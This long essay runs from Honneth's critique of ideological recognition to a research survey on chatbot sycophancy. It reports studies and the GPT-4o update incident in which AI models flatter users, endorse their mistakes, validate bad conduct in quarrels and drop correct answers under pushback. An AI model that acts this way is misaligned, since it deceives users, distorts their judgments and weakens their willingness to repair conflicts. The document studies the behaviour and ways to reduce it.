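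In *Social freedom as ideology*, Ng (2019) defends the test and proposes a version based on how far an institution materially fulfils its promises to the people they address, particularly the most disadvantaged. A clerk with savings may well enjoy choosing her own shifts, so the answer should depend more on a clerk who worries about rent. Ng prefers this version to Honneth's approach in his later book *Freedom's Right*, where he treats falling wages and insecure jobs as "misdevelopments", anomalies whose causes lie outside the basic rules of the market. She objects that an institution can produce disadvantage by working exactly as it should, a possibility her version allows for. It does not end the dispute about what freedom at work means, but it makes it harder for those who profit from the arrangement to settle the dispute in their own favour.

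Rutherford's other counterexamples are investment bankers, police officers and border guards. Society esteems their work as valuable and backs that esteem with money or authority, so he finds no gap between the two. He thinks the ideology lies in the claim that this work is valuable, or at least more valuable than other work. The bankers should not be much of a problem for Honneth, because his essay concerns praise that makes people accept a subordinate place, and investment bankers do not occupy one. Overrating them may well be ideological, but it does not make them accept a burden. Border guards are a harder case, because they may take on unpleasant or dangerous duties, and some of the harm falls on the people they turn away. The brave soldier, one of Honneth's own examples, is harder still. A man who came home to a medal, a pension and the admiration of his town had received the glory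 that the recruiters promised him, so his recognition was genuine by Honneth's test.

Mesbahian (2020), in *The Limits of Recognition*, argues that fulfilling the promises of recognition can itself be the danger. He quotes the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who writes about freedom and equality under capitalism. People do exercise their rights when they sign an employment contract, but the way they do so creates "a new, if hidden, way of being unfree and exploited". His main case is the struggle of Indigenous peoples in Canada for self-determination. The state can offer them inclusion on its own terms. Even if it kept every promise, they would gain rights and standing within a framework they had not accepted, and Mesbahian thinks this would assimilate the identity they wanted to preserve. Drawing on the political philosopher James Tully, he argues that they are struggling over the terms of recognition,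 so fulfilling the existing terms more completely would not help them.

### Would people refuse the praise if they knew?

Critics of a form of recognition that people accept can also appeal to Honneth's assumption that those people would reject it if they had full information. Honneth made this assumption about normalising recognition, but Rutherford also applies it to ideological recognition. He asks whether Elizabeth would give up her femininity once someone explained how it had formed and what it was for, and he thinks she might not. Many people know there is no good reason to give girls pink toys, or to expect women but not men to wear make-up, and most of them go along with these norms anyway.

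The make-up example proves less than Rutherford wants. A woman who finds the expectation arbitrary but wears make-up to a job interview has still rejected the norm in her own judgment. She follows it because she might not get the job otherwise. Honneth could therefore count her as evidence for his assumption.

Elizabeth's attachment is a better objection. Her femininity is part of what she likes about herself, and Allen expects that such an attachment can survive even after a woman comes to think it unjustified. Allen takes this from Judith Butler, who holds that children depend on recognition to become anyone at all, and therefore tend to deny that it also subordinates them. But Angella notes that Allen only partly agrees with Butler, since she thinks this dependence makes children vulnerable but need not end in subordination. Angella is more hopeful than Allen. Psychoanalysts, whose work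 both Allen and Honneth value, have found that people can sometimes gradually rework such attachments. Rutherford also grants that gender roles have changed, which could hardly have happened if nobody ever outgrew their upbringing.

Even if people could drop any attachment they judged to be bad, the test would have a further problem. Honneth asks what Elizabeth would choose if she had all the facts, but her parents' praise helped form the tastes and self-image she would use to weigh them. If she considered the facts and stayed as she was, a critic could not tell whether the praise had been harmless or had shaped her into accepting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of psychological accounts of recognition make the related point that people who have adapted their preferences to what is available to them may not even notice disrespect. Informed rejection of a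 form of praise is therefore much stronger evidence against it than informed acceptance is in its favour.

### The systems behind the praise

Rutherford traces these failures to the way Honneth built his theory. Honneth began by criticising Marxists who explained every part of society by its economy, and writers such as Althusser, who held that people mostly do what the system requires. Such theories left little room for people to change their society through struggle. Honneth therefore centred his theory on interaction between people and treated conflicts over moral norms as the main source of social change. Rutherford argues that, as a result, Honneth pays too little attention to how economic and administrative systems shape the norms by which people recognise each other.

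In the family, for instance, Honneth looks for love and the self-confidence that comes from it. Michael Thompson, whom Rutherford cites, points out that children also learn there to take ideas about consumption, gender, race and class for granted. Elizabeth's parents took the ideal of the sweet, obedient girl from a society that assigns different roles to the sexes, and by praising her for meeting it they help maintain those roles. Someone who asks only whether they sincerely affirm her and act accordingly will find nothing wrong.

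Rutherford admits that one can overstate this charge. Honneth does connect the praise of entrepreneurial employees with deregulation, and Rutherford concedes that the theory handles that case better than Elizabeth's. He also thinks Thompson exaggerates in the other direction, because if norms of recognition only served the system, nobody could use them to criticise it. Rutherford wants to shift the emphasis so that critics also ask what function a form of recognition has. He only hints at how this would work, and he offers no full moral criterion of his own, saying only that Elizabeth's role limits her capacity to flourish.

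Kristina Lepold comes to a similar conclusion in *Recognition and Power in Honneth's Critical Theory of Recognition*. She argues that Honneth opposes recognition to power because of his method, not through bad theorising. He belongs to the Frankfurt School, which tries to criticise a society from within, and he thinks a critic can do this only by adopting the perspective of the people who take part in it. Lepold replies that a theorist also needs an observer's perspective to see how recognition may support a bad social arrangement. Rutherford cites *Recognition and Ambivalence* (2021), which Lepold edited with Heikki Ikäheimo and Titus Stahl, as a sign that philosophers increasingly see recognition as both freeing and dominating.

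But to tell whether praise is ideological, an observer needs a moral standard as well as knowledge of the praise's function. Praise for nurses, for example, helps keep hospitals running, and that is no objection to it. The observer must also judge whether the arrangement the praise supports is bad for the people in it.

### How much of the test survives

Elizabeth and the decorated soldier show that recognition can keep people in a subordinate role without any gap between promise and fulfilment. Honneth could have kept his definition and given such cases another name. He was right not to, since his essay began from the worry that praise makes people content with subordination, and Elizabeth is an example. Nor is a gap enough to make recognition ideological, because fulfilment may only be delayed, and praise that nobody believes will not make anyone submit.

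The test still works for an important group of cases. If people believe the praise, take on burdens because of it, and cannot get what it promises under the present order, there is good reason to call the praise ideological. The critic can say this without claiming to know better than the employees what is worth wanting, which is an advantage over appealing to objective values.

When people do get what the praise promises, the critic needs another test. Rutherford's emphasis on function suggests asking whom the praise serves. Others look at its effect on freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Tully with the idea of judging struggles for recognition by whether they give people more room to think and act differently. Allen, as Angella describes her view, similarly understands emancipation as making fixed relations of power flexible again. Neither standard can require recognition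 to be free of all pressure, so its effect on freedom is a matter of degree. *Honneth, Butler and the Ambivalent Effects of Recognition* argues, following Butler, that one act of recognition can both affirm people and push them towards a norm, and that better recognition would not remove the power involved.

Neither Rutherford nor Angella proposes combining the two questions, but each question covers a weakness in the other. Praise for nurses serves the hospital but may leave them as free as before to argue about staffing or resign. A piano teacher's praise may narrow what a pupil does with her afternoons, but mostly for the pupil's own good. Even when people get what the praise promises, it becomes suspect if it mainly serves others and also makes the recipients less able to question the role or leave it. Elizabeth's upbringing meets both conditions in a society where men benefit from women's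 deference. Her case is unusually clear because her parents praise her partly for being reluctant to object. The soldier's case is less clear because, although the praise served the state, how far it weakened his ability to refuse depends on whether he could have stayed at home without disgrace.

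## Why do chatbots flatter, and how often?

Knowing how praise came about makes it easier to judge whom it serves. Elizabeth's parents praised her because they loved her and had absorbed their society's ideas about girls. Explaining a chatbot's praise requires looking at the people who rate its answers, the developers who train it on those ratings, and the company that sells it. Researchers understand the training fairly well. Raters slightly prefer agreeable answers, a second model learns this preference, and further training amplifies it. The role of commercial motives is harder to establish because most of the evidence is inside the companies.

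### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The second model, called a reward model, gives any answer a score, which is its reward. Developers fit it to many choices that raters have made between two answers to the same request. The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, raters should choose A half the time, and the further r_A exceeds r_B, the closer the probability comes to 1. Read backwards, the formula gives the difference in reward that a given preference implies:

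r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

If the developers then trained the chatbot to pursue reward alone, it might drift towards any odd text that the reward model happened to overrate. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty has a simple form:

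new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The smaller β is, the weaker the penalty, and the more a difference in reward counts.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot has only two possible replies to the dog groomer and at first gives each half the time. One calls her plan exceptional, and the other points out that she has twelve minutes per dog. Raters prefer the flattering reply in 55% of comparisons, so the difference in reward is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. The chatbot then gives the flattering reply about 88% of the time.

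The raters in this example favor flattery by only 55 to 45, but the chatbot flatters nearly nine times in ten because setting β to 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. With β = 1, the chatbot would have matched their 55:45 split.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so 0.1 here is 10 in their notation.) Their theorems also show when the effect is small or reverses. Much depends on the original model, because training has little to amplify if the model already gives the right answer with confidence. If the chatbot in the example had started out flattering the groomer 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to only about 7%.

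Even if raters prefer flattery in most comparisons, training won't necessarily increase it, because the strength of each preference also counts. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten the flattering answer wins 55% of the votes, but in the tenth it is so fawning that 90% of raters reject it. The average of the implied reward differences is then slightly below zero, and light training would make the chatbot a little less flattering. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others, so the direction may change as training gets stronger.

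Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest. Having more answers to choose from increased agreement with the mistake on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and reduced it on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on some questions and more flattering on others. These questions all had correct answers that a reward model could recognise. A request for feedback on a business plan has no such answer,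 so there is presumably less to offset the appeal of praise.

### How much do raters like agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made the first well-known attempt to trace the behaviour to human ratings. They tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants judged arguments, poems and mathematical solutions more favourably when users said they liked or had written them. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%. When users asked "Are you sure?" about correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

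To find out why chatbots flatter, researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human ratings collected by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe the answers in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature made more than about a 6-percentage-point difference to an answer's chance of being chosen, and raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers to score well on the preference model used to train Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

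Later researchers often cited this work to support a simpler explanation, that people like flattery and chatbots learn to supply it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked that explanation against three sets of human ratings and found a weaker preference for agreement than the explanation requires. They scored how far each answer agreed with the user, then counted how often raters preferred the answer that agreed more.

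| Ratings | Winner more agreeable | Equal | Winner less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. The 55% preference in the worked example is therefore realistic. However, these figures do not measure a taste for flattery alone, because they include many cases in which the user was right and agreement was the correct response.

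Cases in which the user was wrong are more telling, and the results differ by dataset. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won. Higher stakes strengthened the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena and weakened it in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that how developers collect ratings matters. Chatbot Arena takes votes from the public on an open website, while Community Alignment recruits annotators in five countries for a study of differing values.

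This contrast fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more bias towards agreement when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Voters in Chatbot Arena judge replies to their own questions. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not confirm the conjecture, but it gives developers a reason to be wary of users' ratings of their own conversations.

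Raters like some kinds of flattery and dislike others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 877 people read conversations with chatbots and rated the chatbots' behaviour. Their ratings separated sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. They viewed excited chatbots favourably and obsequious ones unfavourably, while uncritical agreement had mixed associations. They also tended to see sycophantic chatbots as empathetic. If raters in preference training react similarly, they will mark down obvious grovelling but may reward praise that sounds like enthusiasm or concern.

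Rewards no longer come only from human raters. Developers often have another language model grade the answers according to a written rubric, and a rubric that rewards support can introduce the same fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasised or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

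Some flattery arises only after training. In tests of 14 models, the same researchers placed a profile of the user directly before the user's question, as a chatbot with a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points, the largest effect they measured. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also increased agreement, even when that person was not the user. A long stretch of analytical text slightly reduced it. A chatbot that remembers the dog groomer's dislike of her office job may therefore be more likely to approve her plan.

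### The GPT-4o update

Between 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot flattering them by applauding poor ideas and risky decisions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions over the weekend and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI published a short explanation the next day and a longer one on 2 May. It acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the updated chatbot had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One would expect this from the amplification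 theory, and the buttons are a clear case of people rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation as consistent with their account.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. The company later promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

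The restored GPT-4o was still warm and talkative, and many people had become attached to it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested, some describing the loss of a friend, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that some users had asked for the old style because nobody in their lives had ever supported them. OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but users protested again.

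Users complained about flattery in April and about its absence in August, though they were not necessarily the same users. Those who complained in August may have missed the model's humour or its way of writing as much as its praise. Still, the lesson for a company was that it could lose some of its most devoted customers by making its product less flattering.

### Are chatbots optimised for engagement?

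Critics often say that chatbots flatter because companies optimise them for engagement, as they do social media feeds. They are conflating several things that could affect flattery differently.

Preference training can produce sycophancy without a commercial motive, because it rewards answers that raters like at the time, whether or not they ever use the chatbot again. The raters in HH-RLHF were paid workers rather than customers, and they still slightly favoured agreement. A charity that trained a chatbot on the same ratings would face the same problem.

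Retention metrics record whether people come back. A company can use them to choose between versions of a model without including them in the reward. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It said that it also looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times in November 2025 that this measure had counted in favour of the April update. In trials, users were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI then released, although the staff who assessed the model's manner had found it too eager to validate people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that in October OpenAI had set an internal goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% before the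 end of the year.

The company's statement and the newspaper's report can both be true, because a company can ignore time spent and still favour chatbot versions that bring people back. This is like picking the highest-scoring of several answers. If flattery makes people return, the company will tend to choose the more flattering version. But people also return to things that are useful, so the metric alone does not show that a company is exploiting anyone.

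Subscriptions create a weaker incentive to prolong conversations. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and chats for another hour uses more of the company's computing power but brings in no extra money. But the company needs subscribers to renew, and the response to GPT-4o's removal suggests that attachment can affect whether they do.

Advertising ties revenue to use more directly, since more conversations create more places for advertisements. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for US users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said that advertisers would not influence the answers and that it did not optimise for time spent. Advertising in ChatGPT cannot explain the April 2025 update, which came well before the test, but it may affect how much flattery the company tolerates in future.

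The public evidence supports a fairly narrow version of the critics' claim. OpenAI considered whether users came back when it decided to release at least one sycophantic model, despite doubts among its own staff. There is no good evidence that the company set out to make the model flatter people, or that it trained the model directly on retention. But a company can benefit from flattery it didn't intend, and if it keeps a flattering version once it knows that flattery brings users back, it does so by choice.

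### Measuring flattery without a right answer

The best-known measure of social sycophancy is a benchmark that Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image that a person wants to maintain in company. They score four ways in which a chatbot can protect the user's face too much:

- validation, or telling users that their feelings and views are understandable or right;
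- indirectness, or hedging where clear advice would help;
- framing, or accepting the assumptions in a question without challenging them;
- moral sycophancy, or siding with whichever party to a conflict happens to be asking.

For the first three, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label whether each reply shows the behaviour. Its labels agreed with those of three human experts at least 83% of the time for each behaviour. A model's score is its rate minus the rate among human replies to the same questions. A score of zero means that the model affirms people as often as humans do, and 0.50 means that it does so 50 percentage points more often.

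They tested 11 models between March and September 2025. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, the differences from human replies were large.

| Behaviour | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 88% | 60% |

Some of this is surely ordinary politeness. Asked how a married woman with a baby could be more confident in making friends, one human suggested a mother-and-baby group, while a chatbot first assured her that her feelings were normal. That seems harmless. Cheng and colleagues therefore added 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the consensus was that they were. The models still protected the poster's face 46 percentage points more often than the top-voted human comments did. People go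 to this forum for blunt verdicts, so the human baseline is harsh, but a chatbot that reassures someone who has plainly behaved badly is doing more than being polite.

Unlike the other models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash validated these posters about as often as the humans did, and it accepted the posters' framing less often than the humans did. High scores are therefore not inevitable. A model's score on one kind of sycophancy also predicts little about its score on another, since Gemini was the most sycophantic model in an earlier test of agreement with factual errors.

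A model might disagree with Reddit users because it applies different moral standards, not because it is flattering the poster. To separate these explanations, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had sided with the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other party's point of view. They gave each model the two versions separately and let it say only whether the narrator was in the wrong. A model with any consistent standard should not clear both parties, but on average the models did so in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

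This is the strongest part of the benchmark because it does not depend on Reddit being right, but it has weaknesses. No Reddit user judged the rewritten stories, and a narrator who chooses which facts to mention may really have a better case in that version. The restricted answer also does not let a model say that neither party did wrong, so a model that consistently holds this view would count as sycophantic. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project, Wang reports that DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, shows less moral sycophancy, but a project of that size is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

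A related measure is how often replies explicitly endorse what the user did. Cheng (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the published version of the study found that humans endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and that the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The "50%" is therefore best read as percentage points, which means the models endorsed users' actions about twice as often as humans did.

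### Attempts to reduce it

The simplest remedy is to tell the chatbot not to flatter. Cheng and colleagues found that a plain instruction to be less validating or less indirect removed the behaviour even where it was appropriate. When they added that the chatbot should hold back only when appropriate, the results became erratic. On everyday advice, GPT-4o accepted users' framing 58 percentage points less often than humans did, but validated users more than it had without the instruction.

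Rewriting the user's message in the third person worked better. When "I want to leave my job" becomes "a woman wants to leave her job", the chatbot has nobody's face to protect. This cut GPT-4o's excess validation from 76 to 32 percentage points on the posts where the narrator was at fault. But GPT-4o still cleared both parties to a conflict 35% of the time, down from 40%.

Developers can also retrain the model. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They chose the preferred answers to match human behaviour, so where humans had not affirmed the user, the preferred answer did not either. For Llama-3-8B on everyday advice, this reduced excess indirectness from 73 to 11 percentage points and excess validation from 59 to 38. Training aimed specifically at framing had almost no effect.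 Challenging a framing is harder than leaving out a compliment because the chatbot has to identify what the user has taken for granted, which in the dog groomer's case requires doing the division.

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward used in training. Developers would subtract a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief, choosing the smallest amount that stops training from making such answers more common. In the worked example, this amount is the 0.20 that the raters' preference had added, and subtracting it returns the split to 50:50. The method otherwise preserves as much as possible of what the chatbot learned from raters. But it only prevents an increase, so it does not cure a model that was already sycophantic before preference training. It also requires a reliable way to detect endorsement and to know that the belief is false, which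 is missing when someone asks whether a plan is any good. Shapira and colleagues have proved that their correction is the smallest possible but have not yet tested it in training.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues would start with the ratings. They recommend using more representative raters and checking how often raters prefer answers that agree with claims that need correcting, so that developers can give those comparisons less weight. This would deal with the cause, but someone would have to decide which claims need correcting.

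### Recent rates

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a model designed to minimise sycophancy, and independent tests partly support this. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, report an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, who scored the intensity of open praise in long conversations. The average score in ChatGPT fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5. In the ELEPHANT tests, though, GPT-5 accepted unsupported assumptions more often than any other model, and it still validated users far more than humans did. OpenAI seems to have reduced open praise more than subtler forms of sycophancy.

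Klem and Peters tested four more recent models on the Reddit conflicts. Researchers usually access a model through its programming interface, which is meant for software developers. Most people instead use a website or app, where the company has added its own instructions and features. Klem and Peters sent the same messages both ways and collected 57,000 responses. The table shows the share of sycophantic results across all four ELEPHANT behaviours, without subtracting a human baseline.

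| Model | Consumer website | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four chatbots are more sycophantic in the version the public uses than in the version researchers usually measure. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their consumer products to be warm and supportive, but their experiment cannot show which feature is responsible. DeepSeek is the exception because of the moral test, where it cleared both parties in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface but in 43.0% on its website. The company's additions to the website version evidently made the chatbot more consistent in that respect.

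These figures apply to one type of conversation and to the products as they were when Klem and Peters tested them. Some of the responses they count as indirect or validating may just be tactful. Even so, the differences between the website and the programming interface show that a company can change how much its chatbot flatters without training a new model.

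## What does a chatbot's affirmation do to people?

Researchers have run many randomised experiments on chatbot flattery since 2025. In most of them, flattery made people surer of their opinions and keener to use the chatbot again. There is much less evidence that it changes how people value themselves over time. In one large experiment, a mildly flattering chatbot brought people's choices closer together and made some of them more accurate.

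The experiments are relevant to four parts of a person's relation to self. The longest trial lasted four weeks, so the table below includes no controlled evidence of effects over longer periods.

| Part of the relation to self | Longest randomised test |
|---|---|
| Momentary self-regard | Twelve conversations over three weeks |
| Lasting self-esteem | Three weeks, by indirect measures |
| Capacity for self-correction | One short conversation for quarrels, politics and decisions; three weeks for intellectual humility |
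| Reliance on the chatbot | Three weeks for flattery; four weeks for friendliness |

### Who was in the right?

The best-known experiments concern quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Without knowing Reddit's verdict, each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's conduct or agreed with Reddit. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

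In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial products do, and the others got one that disapproved. The next table shows how the flattered participants' ratings differed from those of the other group on scales from 1 to 7, with the percentage difference in brackets.

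| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

These figures imply that, in the live conversations, people with the critical chatbot rated their own rightness at about 4.2, near the middle of the scale, and people with the flattering one at about 5.2. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions and did not check whether anyone later reconciled.

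The effects were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because people remember far more about their own quarrels than a reply can mention. The smaller effect is also harder to call a mistake, because Reddit users had blamed the posters in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones. Some participants who became more confident that they were right may have been correct.

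A warm, human-sounding reply changed people's judgments no more than a machine-like one, so making a chatbot sound colder would probably not help. Labelling a reply as AI-written did not change its influence either, although people trusted it less than the same reply labelled as human. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and this omission may account for part of the harm.

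Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who thought their adviser objective were influenced more. People can recognise flattery when asked about it in a questionnaire. In an experiment in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated the highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than the others (Cohen's d = 2.32). If ratings follow a bell curve, this means that a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of one of the others about 95% of the time. People may be worse at noticing flattery when they have asked for advice and the answer is in their favour.

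The main weakness of the quarrel experiments is that they compare approval with disapproval rather than with a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The differences in the table may therefore come partly from flattery making people surer and partly from criticism making them less sure, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

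*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. A second model removed validating language from its replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other party more than those who used the neutral one, and they were just as ready to consider the other party's perspective. These results do not contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who used different measures, but they suggest that criticism may have produced a good part of the difference in the quarrel experiments. People may need someone to object openly before they reconsider their own part in a quarrel, and a balanced answer may not be enough.

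### Beliefs and decisions

Similar effects appear in politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, including gun rights and abortion (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. They enjoyed the flattering ones because of the validation, but their attitudes shifted because of the one-sided choice of facts. This fits the quarrel experiments, where tone also mattered less than content.

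These effects came from chatbots that the researchers had instructed to flatter or disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the same experiments. Their own study is the strongest evidence that a flattering chatbot doesn't necessarily distort people's judgment.

Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 Americans each do ten of 30 tasks that economists commonly use, such as investing savings, estimating a tax bill or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for up to four minutes. One version of the chatbot resembled ordinary consumer products, and the other had instructions to make people confident in the way they were leaning.

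The ordinary chatbot brought people who began on opposite sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened in one. The chatbot was sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when that consideration favoured the user's leaning. But if its flattery had simply confirmed people's first thoughts, the two sides should have ended up further apart. With a more flattering version, the 29-point difference grew to 59 and most of the benefit disappeared, but people still ended up no further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82.3% thought the ordinary chatbot would push people apart.

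The most likely explanation is that the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The rest did not, and some of those may have been new to the user. In tasks with a correct answer, people became more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. They also became more confident, by 0.14 standard deviations, but the increase is not overconfidence if they are right more often.

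This does not make the quarrel experiments wrong. In a quarrel, the chatbot knows only what the user has told it, so it can add fewer facts than it can about taxes or investments. People's self-image is also more at stake in a quarrel, though Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and the rest. The dog groomer's request falls in between. Her hopes depend on the plan, but the chatbot could still have told her something useful about her schedule while being kind.

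Flattery is a clearer obstacle when people are trying to learn. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested novices on their beliefs before and after they used a chatbot to solve problems, and reports that the less sycophantic of two chatbots turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

A 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason helps explain why agreement can prevent learning. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" will try 8, 10, 12, hear that it fits, and grow more confident. But the actual rule is any three rising numbers, and only a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is too narrow. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) adapts this kind of problem to chatbots in an experiment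 with 557 people, comparing feedback that confirms a person's guess with feedback that challenges it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite work by Batista and Griffiths on Wason's task as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation.

These tests of self-correction show that flattery can make people less likely to correct a particular mistake. They all took place during or just after a short session, so they do not show that people gradually lose the ability to correct themselves.

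### Feeling valued and valuing oneself

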